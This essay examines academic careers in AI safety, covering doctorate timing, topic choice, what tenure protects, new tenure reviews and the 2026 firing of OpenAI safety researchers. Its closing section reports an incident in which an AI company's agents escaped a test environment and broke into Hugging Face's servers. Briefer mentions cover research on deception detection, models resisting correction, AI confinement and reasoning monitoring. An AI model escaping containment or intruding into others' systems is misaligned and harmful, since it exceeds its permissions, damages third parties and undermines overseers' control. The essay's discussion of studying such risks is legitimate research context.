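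Waiting for tenure before working on safety could take 13 years. Someone who started a doctorate in 2026, finished in five years, and spent two years as a postdoc and six on the tenure track would get tenure in 2039. The new professor would then have to learn another field, find new collaborators and keep supervising students who had joined to work on something else. Persuading people who already have tenure is a quicker way to get safety research from tenured professors. In the same discussion, eca reported cases in which students had influenced their supervisors' research directions, and suggested trying this for a year before committing 15 years to an academic career.

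### Leaving for a company, institute or government

The advice to leave academia comes mainly from people who have done so. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* is by someone who quit a German doctorate in AI safety. In the author's experience, most academic papers have no practical effect, and academics often choose problems without knowing which ones matter to the companies building the most advanced models. People inside those companies hear about new safety problems immediately and can implement solutions.

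The same author gives a good argument for staying in academia. A safety organisation that loses one applicant will usually hire someone else interested in safety, but a university might give the doctoral place to someone with no interest in it. A safety researcher may therefore add more to safety research overall by taking the university place, even if the job at the safety organisation is more useful.

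Jascha Sohl-Dickstein of Anthropic tells researchers in a 2025 talk, *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days of the Anthropocene*, to plan as if they have two to five years left to contribute intellectually. Sohl-Dickstein mocks a student who expects human-level AI in three years but plans to spend two finishing a doctorate, then do a postdoc and apply for professorships. The talk's advice for anyone who stays in academia is to do something that is possible only there.

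Sohl-Dickstein works for a company that competes with universities for researchers, so listeners should allow for possible bias. Short AI timelines are a stronger reason not to delay safety work than to avoid academia. A professor hired in 2027 who starts on safety immediately could produce useful work by 2029, while one who waits for tenure would start around 2033. Doctoral students can also start before they graduate.

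80,000 Hours considers transformative AI plausible by the end of the 2030s but thinks a person's fit for a particular doctorate probably matters more than when it arrives. Students can do useful work during the degree and leave if the outlook changes. This advice is harder to accept for someone who agrees with Sohl-Dickstein. Gleave and colleagues estimate that learning to lead research takes around five years, which makes that path unattractive to people who expect transformative AI within five years.

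A doctorate may still help people who want to leave academia later. Chughtai (2024), in *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, says that government agencies care more about credentials than small start-ups do. Chughtai also suggests that more people should consider setting up a safety laboratory as a professor, which requires a doctorate. Applying takes little effort compared with doing the degree, and a student who gets a better offer can turn down the place or leave the programme.

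The table gives the conditions under which each kind of advice makes most sense.

| Advice | Acceptance of safety research | Time available | Cost of changing topic | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work on safety openly now | Some colleagues already respect it | Short or long | None, since the topic stays the same | Other jobs offer less freedom |
| Choose topics that count as mainstream | Colleagues need only value the methods | Enough for a few papers | Low, because the skills carry over | The candidate wants to keep several options |
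| Wait until tenure | Too low to risk a career on | About 13 years from the start of a doctorate | Low after tenure | Few good jobs outside academia |
| Leave academia | Unimportant | Short | Low, or no wish to return | A good offer elsewhere |

For most technical researchers, choosing a safety topic that is also mainstream seems the least risky of these options, because it depends least on predictions about AI or the job market. The main drawback is that there is no mainstream method for studying some important safety questions, so people who follow this advice won't work on them.

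### Would a weaker department suit a safety professor?

Some people on AI safety forums argue that a university with a weak computer science department could be a good place for a safety professor. Ideally, the university would be rich, strong in mathematics and about to spend heavily on computer science. A new professor could join during a wave of hiring and become the university's main authority on AI safety, with little competition for interested students, whereas at Berkeley or MIT they would be one of several safety professors.

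A weaker department can have some advantages. Its CSRankings score rises more with each additional paper, so its chair has a reason to value someone who publishes regularly. At universities such as Yale, the undergraduates may be excellent even if the department has trouble attracting doctoral students. A governance scholar might also care more about colleagues in law, philosophy and public policy than about the size of the machine learning group.

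The main objection is that good professors, doctoral students and grants attract one another. Even a rich university that lacks them can't easily attract them with money, and its professors will probably find it harder to recruit. This may affect safety researchers less than others, because some students choose a doctorate to work with a particular safety professor. Krueger was willing to move anywhere in the world, but would have reconsidered academia without an offer from a university in the top 50 to 100.

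Few candidates can choose between several departments. Berkeley alone took in about 50 doctoral students in AI in one year, and a typical student there can't count on a professorship even at a top-25 department. Most people are deciding whether to accept the one offer they have. A department outside the top tier could suit someone with established collaborators and outside funding. It would be riskier for someone who needs senior colleagues to explain safety research to the rest of the department at tenure.

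### Advice from before 2023

Older advice often treats safety as a subject to discuss carefully. For example, Gleave's *Careers in Beneficial AI Research* (2020) has a section on how to discuss beneficial AI in PhD applications. Applicants today still have to explain their projects clearly, but they can name many more professors who publish on safety.

The scientific argument has changed too. Around 2022, *The role of academia in AI Safety* called for safety to become a respected academic field, arguing that peer review forces people to solve concrete problems and that the public relies on academia to distinguish science from quackery. One critic replied that the pressure to publish would push researchers towards experiments on existing systems. These would be much less useful, the critic argued, because advanced AI would probably be very different.

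Companies have since built far more capable AI by extending the same basic methods, so experiments on current models look more relevant than the critic expected. The critic had a better point about subjects that are hard to turn into papers, since conceptual research has gained much less than interpretability from the growth of safety research at conferences.

In 2021, eca suggested that researchers with a good idea could ask an altruistic donor for money and work outside existing institutions. Some people thought donors were so generous that a postdoc at a top-five university might be better than tenure at a much less famous one. But by late 2024, according to Chughtai, independent researchers found it significantly harder to get funding. Academia looks better by comparison, because a doctorate or a professorship offers several years of pay without a new application every few months.

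Some advice about learning to program is also out of date. 80,000 Hours quotes a hiring test from Google DeepMind's safety team, which was whether an applicant could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. AI can now do much of that coding. Gleave and colleagues' reasons for doing a doctorate are less dated, because they concern learning to choose good research questions and judge whether the results matter.

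### A third-year student's choice

A hypothetical third-year doctoral student in the United States wants to become a computer science professor and has one paper at a main conference. She can start one of two projects in January 2027, and she plans to apply for jobs in December 2028. The interpretability project would test whether a method for detecting deception inside a language model still works after further training. The conceptual project would examine what it means for a model to have a goal, and when such a model would resist correction.

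She expects the interpretability project to take nine months. If deadlines fall at their usual times, she could submit the paper to ICLR in September 2027 and, if reviewers rejected it, to ICML in January and NeurIPS in May 2028. With a 27% chance of acceptance each time, which was roughly ICLR's rate in 2026, the chance of at least one acceptance would be

$$1-(1-0.27)^3 \approx 0.61$$

The conceptual project might take 15 months, which would leave her time to submit only to NeurIPS. Even if reviewers liked both kinds of work equally, she would have a 27% chance of having a conference paper accepted before she applied. The calculation treats each submission as independent, although a weak paper will probably be rejected everywhere. Still, the extra time alone would put her at a large disadvantage.

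Most of the published advice favours interpretability for juniors. Gleave and colleagues note that it gives quick feedback from experiments, so students depend less on a mentor to spot bad ideas. Students can also do much of the work on small models with a university's computers. According to 80,000 Hours, those who later leave academia will find more jobs in empirical research than in theory.

There are good arguments on the other side. Interpretability is already the largest safety subfield at the main conferences, and Hammond advises students to avoid crowded areas. Sohl-Dickstein thinks that safety research often still lacks foundations, including the right questions to ask, which is a reason to do conceptual work. By 2028 an AI system might run a routine comparison of detection methods in a few days. *AGI safety career advice* adds that being a great fit for a job matters more than most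 differences between jobs, so a gifted theorist might waste her talent on experiments.

She can do a short test of her fit before deciding. 80,000 Hours suggests that people curious about theory spend 10–100 hours reading about a topic and about as long trying to produce new ideas. She could spend 40 hours on each in January and write a two-page proposal. She could then follow Gleave and colleagues by asking a safety researcher whether answering her question would reduce risk, and a machine learning researcher outside safety whether the project is feasible and interesting.

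Unless the proposal turns out to be exceptional, she should make interpretability her main project and keep the conceptual question as a side project. Hammond recommends working on about two projects at once. The two projects would help each other, since a detector for deception needs a clear account of what counts as deception. She should begin with whichever experiment could change her plans soonest, such as trying the detector on one small model before and after a day of training. 80,000 Hours also describes a route into theory through leading empirical research, so she could return to the conceptual project later.

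The answer would change if she already had four main-conference papers, because a fifth would add less to her application than an original idea she could present in a job talk. It would also change if her advisor were a theorist who knew little about interpretability, or if she preferred to work in a philosophy department.

### Whose advice is missing?

Very few people who left academia have published advice about it, and most of those who did were students when they left. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* describes an unfinished doctorate, which is very different from losing a professorship. An account by a safety researcher who was denied tenure, or who applied to 60 departments and got no interviews, would be more useful to someone considering an academic career. But these researchers may not publish one because they are embarrassed or still applying for jobs.

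Published advice also leaves out professors who discourage students from safety research. They can do so in a private meeting, and have little reason to annoy colleagues by publishing their views. A student might hear that a topic is "too speculative", or that the same paper would do better if it were about robustness. Nobody seems to have surveyed doctoral students about these conversations. Published advice is therefore probably more encouraging than the advice students get in person.

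The people who gave public advice also had their own reasons for their choices. Krueger was explaining a job he had just accepted, and Sohl-Dickstein had already moved to industry. Neither described how a hiring committee had compared a safety candidate with others, which is what juniors most need to know.

A student can fill some of these gaps by asking people directly. Professors who have recently served on hiring committees can say whether a particular record would have earned an interview in their department. Gleave recommends asking an advisor's students hard questions before accepting a place, and former students who quit may answer more frankly than those who still need a reference.

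## Does tenure protect unpopular or long-term research on AI risk?

Tenure protects professors well against losing their jobs over research on AI risk, and gives them some freedom to change topic or wait years for results. But it doesn't pay for students or computing, and it doesn't protect anyone still on probation. Several well-known professors had tenure when they took up AI risk, but fame and outside money probably helped them at least as much.

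### The argument for tenure

The standard American argument for tenure comes from the *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, which the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) agreed on with an association of colleges. It describes tenure as a means to freedom in teaching, research and activities outside the university, and to enough economic security to attract able people to the profession.

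The argument that tenure protects research on AI risk is that a university can't dismiss tenured professors because colleagues or donors dislike their research, and that these professors can choose topics their departments consider unpromising and spend years on a hard problem without publishing much.

The 1940 statement directly covers dismissal and choice of topic but doesn't mention slow research. Tenure protects slow research only indirectly, by making the job secure, and this protection is limited because the statement makes freedom in research "subject to the adequate performance of their other academic duties". A professor who taught well and published nothing for eight years would usually keep the job, but might get smaller raises and more teaching.

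Security against dismissal depends mainly on procedure. Under the statement, if the facts are in dispute, the professor should get the charges in writing before a hearing, be allowed to bring an adviser and have access to a full record. If possible, both a faculty committee and the governing board should consider the case. A university that dismisses a professor should keep paying them for at least another year, unless the offence is very serious.

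The AAUP and the colleges' association also protect public statements. In comments added to their joint statement in 1970, they say that opinions a professor expresses as a citizen are not grounds for dismissal unless they clearly show unfitness for the job. A computer scientist who signs an open letter calling for a pause in AI development should therefore be safe. However, the joint statement isn't law, and it binds a university only as far as the university has written similar rules into its contracts or handbook.

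The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) wants professors who don't yet have tenure to have the same academic freedom as other faculty. This is hard to enforce because a department that dislikes a candidate's topic can vote against tenure and justify it by calling the research weak.

At the November 2025 meeting that Palissery describes, some university leaders suggested that abolishing tenure could encourage innovative research, while other participants worried about academic freedom without it. The criticism of tenure has some merit if six years of cautious work on probation make researchers less original for the rest of their careers.

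### What professors do after they get tenure

The best evidence on how professors use the freedom of tenure comes from *Tenure and research trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, *PNAS*, July 2025). It covers 12,611 professors in 15 disciplines who got tenure at American universities between 2012 and 2015, and compares their publications in the five years before tenure with those in the five years after.

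On average, professors published more each year as tenure approached, peaked the year before it, and then stayed close to that level. But output fell after tenure in business, economics, mathematics, sociology and political science. It stayed high in the other ten disciplines, including computer science, in which professors typically lead grant-funded teams of students and postdocs. A safety researcher with a group of students will therefore probably keep publishing after tenure, while someone who works alone on agent foundations may publish less, as mathematicians tend to.

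Very few people in any discipline stopped publishing, and far more doubled their output. This is evidence against the common complaint that tenure makes professors idle, at least in the first five years after it is granted.

Tripodi and colleagues used an algorithm to group each professor's papers into topics based on shared references. About two-thirds of professors started at least one new topic within five years of getting tenure, about a third dropped one, and almost all kept at least one old topic. A computer scientist who waits for tenure before turning to safety would therefore be more likely to add it to existing work than to switch completely.

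The researchers also measured whether papers were novel for science as a whole. They took every pair of journals in a paper's reference list and compared how often the two appeared together with how often they would in a randomised citation network:

$$z=\frac{\text{observed pairings}-\text{expected pairings}}{\text{standard deviation of expected pairings}}$$

If two journals appeared together 40 times, and the randomised network gave an average of 100 with a standard deviation of 20, the pair would score −3. A paper counted as novel if the score at the 10th percentile of its pairs was below zero, meaning that roughly a tenth or more of its pairs appeared together less often than chance would predict. A paper that cited both machine learning and moral philosophy journals might qualify.

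Professors' papers were slightly more likely to be novel after tenure. The researchers compared each professor's papers within the same subfield and found a difference of 1.6 percentage points. Someone who published 25 papers in the five years after tenure would have about 0.4 more novel ones than before. The difference was only 0.7 points among papers in the same journal, so much of the change may come from publishing in different journals.

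After tenure, papers also became less likely to be among the most-cited 5% for their subfield and year, and the number of such papers fell too. Professors tended to publish their most-cited paper before tenure. After tenure, papers on new topics did better than papers that continued old ones.

Riskier research could produce this combination of more novelty and fewer hits, because unusual projects fail more often. But professors who put less effort into each paper, or who had already used their best ideas, would also have fewer hits. Citation data can't show which explanation is right.

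The study separates the effects of tenure and age more clearly for output than for novelty. Output levelled off around tenure whether people got it six or 14 years after their doctorate, so age alone can't explain the change. People with similar doctorates who worked in Europe or for the American government showed no such turning point, and neither did staff outside the tenure system at two large universities. But novelty rose gradually, with no clear break at tenure. Professors may simply become more adventurous as they get older and better known, and the researchers describe the link as a correlation.

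Everyone in the sample got tenure, so if departments had turned down the assistant professors who took the biggest risks, the study would have missed them. The study also identified tenure by the change in title from assistant to associate professor, which can come before tenure at a few universities, including MIT.

The novelty result is especially uncertain for computer science, because the main measure uses pairs of journals and computer scientists mostly cite conference papers. A second measure that included conferences showed the same overall trend. Neither measure captures whether a topic is unpopular. A paper on language models that deceive their developers could count as conventional if it cited only mainstream machine learning research, and an uncontroversial paper on using AI to grow tomatoes could count as novel.

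### Tenured professors who took up AI risk

No study seems to have compared tenured and untenured academics who took up AI risk, so the main evidence is individual careers. An early case is Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In 1960 he warned in *Science* that people should be quite sure they really want the purpose they give a machine. His public refusal in 1947 to help with research on guided missiles was bolder, because MIT had large military contracts. He remained at MIT, but he was also one of the most famous mathematicians in the country, which may also have protected him.

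Stuart Russell had worked at Berkeley for 30 years when he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016. Many AI researchers still avoided speculating about dangerous machines, but tenure meant he could start the centre without risking his salary. He had also co-written the field's standard textbook, and Open Philanthropy gave about $5.5 million to launch the centre. An obscure tenured professor would have had the same protection against dismissal but much less chance of hiring a team.

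Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, joined the University of Montreal in 1993 and made AI risk a main concern 30 years later. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build safer AI systems. His secure professorship left him free to change direction, but he needed a separate organisation with its own engineers and donors to build the systems.

The timing suggests that a lack of tenure had not kept either of them from working on AI risk earlier. Both had been secure in their jobs for decades when they turned to the subject, as AI became more capable. Thousands of other tenured computer scientists had the same freedom and kept working on something else.

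The experience of Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014, is better evidence that job insecurity affects what academics work on. Tegmark has said that a senior professor warned him that speculative papers could ruin a career. For years afterward, he presented mainstream cosmology as his main work and pursued stranger ideas on the side. Those ideas were about the nature of physical reality, not AI, but an assistant professor interested in agent foundations could reasonably do the same.

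Other academics worked on AI risk before they had tenure. Roman Yampolskiy published a paper on how to confine a dangerous AI in 2012, while he was an assistant professor at the University of Louisville. He also worked on biometrics and security, which gave the department conventional research to judge, and he later got tenure. David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell also worked openly on alignment as assistant professors.

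Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, one of the first academic centres to study AI risk, shows what can happen to a group without permanent posts. Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005. By its account, the philosophy faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed in April 2024. The institute attributed its closure to administrative obstacles, so this isn't clear evidence of hostility to the topic. But the faculty could let the contracts run out without having to show that anyone had done bad research.

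None of these professors seems to have faced a serious attempt at dismissal over AI risk. Tenure may have discouraged such attempts, or nobody may have wanted to make one. The cases therefore provide little evidence of how well tenure would work if a university tried to remove someone.

### What tenure doesn't provide

Tenure guarantees a professor's salary but not funding for a research group. If a doctoral student costs about $80,000 a year, a professor with three students needs $240,000 a year from grants or donors, before paying for computing. Grant reviewers can reject an unpopular project even if its leader has tenure, and a professor who turns to foundations instead depends on a few donors.

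A tenured professor can spend six years on a theory that may never work, but a student who does the same may have only one paper when applying for professorships. A responsible advisor will often give the student a project more likely to produce publications and keep the uncertain one. This slows work on the uncertain project, because most of it falls to a professor who also has classes to teach.

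Tenure therefore helps most with research that needs little besides the professor's time. The table shows how this applies to several kinds of safety research.

| Research | What it needs besides time | How much tenure helps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Very little | A lot |
| Governance research that criticises companies or officials | A few students and public documents | A lot |
| Interpretability on small public models | Students and some computing | Moderately |
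| Training large models with dangerous traits | Students, engineers and a large computing budget | A little |
| Tests of unreleased models | A company's permission | Very little |

The kinds of research that tenure protects best are among those that conferences and grant panels value least, so the protection is useful where it exists. Interpretability now needs less protection because machine learning departments already respect it.

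Many academics will never have tenure. In *Data Snapshot*, an AAUP analysis of federal figures, Colby (2025) found that 32% of American faculty held full-time tenured or tenure-track posts in autumn 2023, down from 53% in 1987. The share with tenure fell from 39% to 23%. These figures exclude medical faculty but include part-time teachers, who made up almost half of the total in 2023.

The decline came mostly from growth in other kinds of post. Between 2002 and 2023, the number of full-time tenured faculty rose by 6%, while the number of full-time faculty ineligible for tenure rose by 65%. The number of tenure-track faculty fell by 7%, which matters more to junior academics because these posts lead to tenure. But Higher Ed Dive (2026) reports that this number then grew by 7% in 2025, the largest rise since at least 2016, although universities have continued to lay people off this year.

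Tenure is more common at the universities where most safety researchers want to work. At the most research-intensive universities, 49% of faculty were tenured or on the tenure track in 2023, according to Colby. The teachers' union NEA (2026) gives a higher figure of 61% for public research universities, probably because it counts only full-time faculty. But a typical safety group may have one tenured professor and a dozen students, postdocs and research scientists on temporary contracts.

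### New reviews of tenured professors

Tenure is becoming weaker at many American public universities, most commonly through regular reviews of professors who already have it. In August 2026, the trustees of the University of Alabama System introduced five-year reviews on their three campuses (Everett, 2026, *UA System trustees put tenured professors under five-year review*). In November, Auburn University's trustees unanimously approved reviews every six years (Greenberg, 2026, *Tenured Auburn Faculty Must Undergo Review Every 6 Years*).

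Several states have passed laws on reviewing tenured professors. Florida allows its public colleges to review them every five years, according to Higher Ed Dive. The Hechinger Report's *Behind the turmoil of federal attacks on colleges* describes a North Dakota law that requires reviews at least every five years and a Utah law that requires annual reviews that include student evaluations. Arkansas went further, letting administrators demand an immediate review at any time and then fire professors or revoke their tenure.

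Other changes make dismissal easier or end tenure for some new hires. According to Scholars at Risk (2026), which campaigns for academic freedom, a Tennessee law from April 2026 gives disciplinary authority to one person and removes other professors from the process. The historians' association AHA (2026) reports that Oklahoma's governor issued an order in February that weakened tenure at research universities and abolished it for new hires at regional universities and community colleges. *Utah Legislative Audit Suggests Reducing Tenure Protections* (Quinn, 2026) reports that Utah's legislative auditors recommended a quicker way to fire tenured professors and suggested that lawmakers consider banning universities from offering more protection than state law does.

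A post-tenure review may do little more than identify people who have stopped working, if colleagues in the same field conduct it and a poor result leads only to a plan for improvement. Most computer scientists would probably pass, since researchers in their field tend to stay productive after tenure.

Reviews are most dangerous for long-term research. Someone who spends ten years on a mathematical theory of safe agents would face two five-year reviews before finishing, and might have few papers to show at either. Even a small risk adds up over a career. If each review carried a 2% chance of losing the job, the chance of losing it at some point in six reviews over 30 years would be

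$$1-0.98^6\approx 0.11$$

The 2% is only an illustration, and the real figure could be far lower. But professors may choose safer topics even if very few lose their jobs, because they know a review is coming.

These changes don't yet affect most of the best-known safety groups. Berkeley, MIT, Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and Johns Hopkins are outside the states named here, and four of the five are private. But some universities planning to hire many AI researchers are in affected states, including Ohio State University, which wants 100 new AI professors. AHA lists Ohio as one of five states that have passed laws to weaken protection for tenured faculty. A candidate with offers from two states may want to compare their rules on reviews and dismissal as well as the salaries.

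No state seems to have changed its tenure rules because of research on AI risk. Governance scholars are probably more exposed than technical researchers, since they may criticise a company the state hopes will build a data centre there, or a law its governor supports.

### Dismissals at an AI company

Safety researchers at companies usually have no comparable protection. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, an Associated Press report, gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers accused the company of putting its own interests before safety.

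Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was its technical contact. Korbak reported being told that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job.

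The other two cases involved different conduct. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. Wang asked the company to remove the access when it was no longer needed, but the IT department did not. Wang later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning readable so people can monitor it. According to the letter, Balesni kept managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

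The researchers also deny leaking information about a new OpenAI model to the press. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct that included several violations, but didn't disclose the details, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the three broke clear rules or OpenAI enforced unclear rules against people whose work had become inconvenient.

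Whichever account is right, the procedure was very different from the one in the 1940 statement. Korbak says OpenAI gave him the reason orally and a security guard then escorted him out of the building. Under the statement, a tenured professor accused of mishandling confidential information should get written charges and a hearing that includes other professors. The university could still dismiss the professor if it proved serious misconduct, but it would have to show its evidence to someone outside management.

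Companies have some reason to act faster than universities, because a leaked description of an unreleased model could be worth a great deal to a competitor, and few university departments hold such secrets. But a quick dismissal without a public explanation can frighten colleagues who did nothing wrong. Korbak and colleagues say former co-workers became afraid to speak, and asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

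Like OpenAI, Elon Musk's AI company xAI has faced such accusations. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) covers a lawsuit by a former xAI engineer who now heads a think tank on AI safety. A court may eventually decide whether the dismissal was illegal, but a lawsuit can take years and doesn't keep the person in the job meanwhile.

A tenured professor would have been better protected than Korbak and Balesni but would have known less about what the company was doing. The two researchers could investigate the Hugging Face incident from the inside. A professor would need the company's agreement to do similar work, and the company could withdraw it even if the professor had tenure.
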